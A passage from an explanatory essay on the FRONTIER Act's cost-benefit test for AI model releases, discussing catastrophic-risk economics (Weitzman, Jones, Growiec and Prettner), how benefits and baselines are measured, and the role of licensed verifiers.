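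The test also allows a model to be more dangerous if it is more useful. A model with $1 trillion in benefits could pass with almost a 1-in-12 chance of killing a million people.

A strict verifier could rely on the bill's requirement that mitigation be "adequate to ensure" that benefits outweigh risk. If the best estimate of the risk is 1 percent but 2 percent is plausible, the expected loss might be $240 billion, and the verifier could conclude that the mitigation does not ensure a net benefit. This reading would add a margin for error, but it still would not require a safeguard merely because its benefits exceeded its cost.

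The bill's test does have a practical advantage, since a verifier needs only two totals. Under a test that required maximizing net benefits, the verifier would have to know what each possible safeguard costs and how much risk it removes, and the developer holds most of that information. But the verifier wouldn't need precise figures to see that spending $1 billion to avert $60 billion in losses is worthwhile.

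### When the worst case dominates

In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman gave the best-known account of how very unlikely disasters can dominate a cost-benefit analysis. Whether they do depends largely on how quickly the probability falls as the disasters get larger. In an invented example that compares a fast decline with a slow one, a disaster that kills a million people has a 1-in-1,000 chance in both cases.

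| Deaths | Expected loss if each tenfold larger disaster is 20 times less likely | Expected loss if it is 5 times less likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $12B | $12B |
| 10 million | $6B | $24B |
| 100 million | $3B | $48B |
| 1 billion | $1.5B | $96B |
| Total | $22.5B | $180B |

The analyst can safely ignore the largest disasters in the middle column, but in the last column they account for most of the loss, and the result depends on a probability that no one can measure. The billion-death disaster has a 1-in-125,000 chance in that column. If the true chance were twice as high, the total loss would be $276 billion, and a model with $200 billion in benefits would fail the test instead of passing.

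A distribution has a fat tail when the probability of outcomes falls only slowly as they become more extreme. Weitzman argued that people should expect fat tails when they have little experience of a danger, because they cannot rule out the worst possibilities. He combined this with a standard assumption in economics, that each further dollar lost hurts more, without limit, as people approach having nothing. The expected loss then becomes infinite, which would justify paying almost any price for a small reduction in the danger. Weitzman treated this result, his "dismal theorem", more as a warning about cost-benefit analysis than as a literal instruction.

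William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem relies on that last assumption. It implies that society should spend without limit to avoid even an infinitesimal chance of ruin, and no society does. Robert Pindyck showed that once the harm has an upper bound, a fat tail does not necessarily justify more spending than a thin one. The FRONTIER calculation has such a bound, the death of all 8 billion or so people alive, so its expected loss is finite. But a loss of $96 quadrillion is still large enough for a 1-in-480,000 chance of it to decide the result of the test.

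Counting future generations would raise the bound again. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that governments do not need to go that far, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes. They object to letting the interests of future people guide policy on catastrophes, as some philosophers propose, because this would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which a democratic government could not impose.

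In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), Cass Sunstein proposes conditions for setting cost-benefit analysis aside and using the maximin rule, under which a decision-maker chooses the option with the least bad worst case. He thinks the rule can make sense when nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, and avoiding that worst case does not cost too much.

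AI partly meets these conditions. If the worst result of releasing a model is extinction and the worst result of withholding it is the loss of $200 billion, maximin favors withholding it. The argument weakens as the lost benefits grow, or if withholding the model could also lead to disaster, such as a pandemic the model would have helped stop. A verifier could not simply adopt maximin under the FRONTIER Act, because the Act requires the verifier to consider probability as well as magnitude.

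### How much extinction risk would growth justify?

Economists have tried to work out how much risk would be worth taking if AI made everyone much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones of Stanford (2023) considered a world where AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but brings a constant yearly chance of extinction, and society chooses how many years to keep using it.

Jones started from the value of a year of life, about $250,000 in the United States, or six times yearly consumption per person. A 1 percent chance of extinction therefore costs the equivalent of 6 percent of consumption. That is less than the gain from 10 percent growth, so society should continue developing AI. If the chance is 2 percent, the cost rises to 12 percent and society should stop immediately.

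As people get richer, another dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. If the yearly risk is 1 percent, society in the model stops when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| How quickly extra consumption loses value | Years of AI use at 1% yearly risk | Total extinction risk accepted | Years of AI use at 2% yearly risk |
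|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 33% | 0 |
| Faster (risk aversion of 2) | 4.5 | 4% | 0 |
| Faster still (risk aversion of 3) | 2.4 | 2% | 0 |

In the first row, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, so society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. In the other two rows, well-being cannot rise above a ceiling, even with infinite wealth, and Jones thinks this is why these versions are much more cautious. He also points out that poor people would accept a larger gamble than rich people, because they have more to gain from growth.

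Longer lives are the main exception. Suppose everyone has a constant 1 percent chance of dying each year and so lives another 100 years on average. If AI halved that chance, the average would rise to 200 years. If we count only the expected life-years of people alive today, that gain would outweigh any one-time extinction risk below 50 percent. Jones's full model is more complicated, but the reason is the same. Lives saved do not lose value as quickly as extra consumption does.

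In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner reach a much stricter limit, although they assume that AI would raise growth to 30 percent a year. With a risk aversion of 1.5 and a 3 percent discount rate, they find AI worth developing only if the one-time risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent, or about 1 in 360. The highest acceptable risk in Jones's simple model is more than 100 times as large.

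A verifier cannot take a usable number from these results, because Jones described his yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent as "completely made up", and doubling the risk reversed his answer. The models are more useful for showing why people disagree. Two people who agree about AI's dangers and economic benefits can still reach different conclusions about releasing it if they differ on how much people who are already comfortable gain from extra wealth.

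Jones later studied how much to spend on making AI safer if it is coming anyway, a question that the FRONTIER Act's test leaves out. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), he assumed a 1 percent chance of extinction, realized once after ten years. He also assumed that spending could eliminate at most half of that risk, and that a full year of national income would buy half of the possible reduction. He valued a life at $10 million and gave no weight to future generations.

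The best policy under these assumptions was to spend 15.8 percent of national income each year for the decade, which would cut the risk to 0.67 percent. Optimal spending is so high because avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's income. Giving weight to a single future generation the size of today's population raised optimal spending to 29.5 percent.

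Jones then ran ten million simulations with different inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of national income, but in about a third of the runs it was zero, typically because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. The economist Danial Lashkari, in a *Discussion* of the paper, praised its boldness but stressed the "huge uncertainty" about its inputs. Jones told Gilson (2026), a writer for Stanford's business school, that he could not give the exact figure.

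Growiec and Prettner also found that even at a 1 percent risk, society should give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid extinction. Both economic models therefore support spending heavily on safeguards that work. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could spend far less if its AI model's benefits already outweighed its risk.

### What counts as a benefit

The growth rates of 10 and 30 percent are assumptions, and forecasts of AI's actual effect vary widely. Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023 that generative AI could raise world output by 7 percent, or almost $7 trillion, over ten years. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American productivity by no more than about 0.7 percent over ten years. Both forecasts predate the current models, and both cover the whole technology, while a verifier must estimate the benefits of one developer's model.

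Revenue is the easiest figure to find, but it is a poor measure of social benefit because it leaves out what users gain beyond the price they pay. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis estimated this gain by asking Americans how much money they would want for giving up generative AI for a month. They put it at $97 billion for 2024, compared with about $7 billion in American revenue for the leading developers.

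Revenue can also overstate the benefits. If a customer switches to a competitor's slightly better model, the competitor gains the whole sale but the customer gains little. Some revenue comes from scammers, and the bill does not specify whether the verifier should subtract the harm they cause from the benefits.

The verifier must also decide what would happen without the model. Suppose the $200 billion is the benefit over having no AI model at all, but an existing model already provides $170 billion of that. The new model then adds only $30 billion, and the break-even probability for a million deaths falls from 1 in 60 to 1 in 400. To be consistent, the verifier should count only the risk that the new model adds.

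The bill partly specifies a baseline for risk but does not specify one for benefits. It excludes danger from information that the public can already find in a similar form somewhere "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot excuse its model's answer by showing that a rival's model gives the same one. If the verifier measures risk against a world without AI models, it should measure benefits against the same world, because otherwise the test will be biased against every new model.

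A second baseline is the same model released later, after more safety work. Suppose the model's $200 billion in benefits arrives evenly over four years, and the model is then obsolete. A one-year delay loses $50 billion. If the delay also halves the 1 percent chance of a million deaths, it averts $60 billion in expected losses, so waiting is better by $10 billion. The model would still pass the FRONTIER Act's test today, because the test compares the model's benefits with its risk, not with the value of waiting.

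This comparison also affects the economic models. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends Jones's model to include ordinary growth without AI and the option to pause for safety work. Both weaken the case for accepting high risks. For instance, if 2 of the 10 percentage points of growth would have happened without AI, using 8 percent in Jones's formula with logarithmic utility lowers the acceptable extinction risk from 33 percent to about 22 percent.

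Delay can do harm beyond lost income. If the model would speed up medical research, and a year's wait would lead to another 900 deaths, those deaths would add a cost of about $11 billion, enough to make the example favor immediate release again. Waiting also achieves less if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime. But a developer always has a reason to claim that a rival is close behind, so a verifier should ask for evidence.

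### Who should do the weighing?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit advocacy group, objects that the bill leaves too much of this judgment to developers. In the group's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, president Brad Carson argues that AI companies would do their own cost-benefit analysis before releasing a high-risk model, even though they have a strong incentive to release it. He credits the bill for letting the government halt deployment.

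The objection is not quite literally right, because the bill has licensed verifiers apply the benefits test to the largest developers. But Carson is right about the decision to release, which the developer makes without needing a verifier's approval. The verifier's report may arrive up to six months later. The system would also start slowly. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year after the first suitable license to hire a verifier. Carson adds that the bill would override state laws immediately.

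Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promotes the idea of independent verification, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. It wants verifiers to compete, improve their methods and lose their licenses if their work fails in practice. King, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, makes a similar case. He expects the market to attract former engineers from AI companies, insurance experts and staff from government safety institutes. He traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to achieve them.

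The argument about expertise is convincing for tests of models and safeguards, which change every few months. The argument about competition is weaker because each developer chooses its own verifier. King thinks developers will avoid verifiers known for being slow or incompetent, but they may also avoid those known for being strict. A verifier can be lenient just by estimating a model's benefits generously.

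The threat of losing a license helps only if someone notices the verifier's mistake. Suppose a verifier approves ten models, each with a 5 percent chance of killing a million people. Each model's expected loss is $600 billion, three times its benefits, so all ten should have failed. If the risks are independent, there is still a 60 percent chance that none of the models causes a disaster and the verifier's record looks perfect.

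Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill protects licensed verifiers from liability for catastrophes involving models they assessed. The only exception is willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which a victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The better check is the Under Secretary's power to order another assessment at any time to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings. The bill would also require Congress's auditors to report each year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry.

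Fathom wants the government to have more tools for making companies close safety gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. This would address part of Carson's objection, because a developer could no longer ignore a bad report without consequences.

Technical skill also does not qualify a verifier to decide whose lives count or what a life is worth. Suppose two verifiers agree that a model has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing extinction. One counts only American deaths, gets an expected loss of about $41 billion and approves the model. The other counts everyone, gets $960 billion and rejects it. The bill lets the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for assessments, which could include a common value for a life, a common baseline and a rule on how to count foreign deaths. Verifiers would still estimate the probabilities, but a public official would make the value judgments and have to defend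 them.
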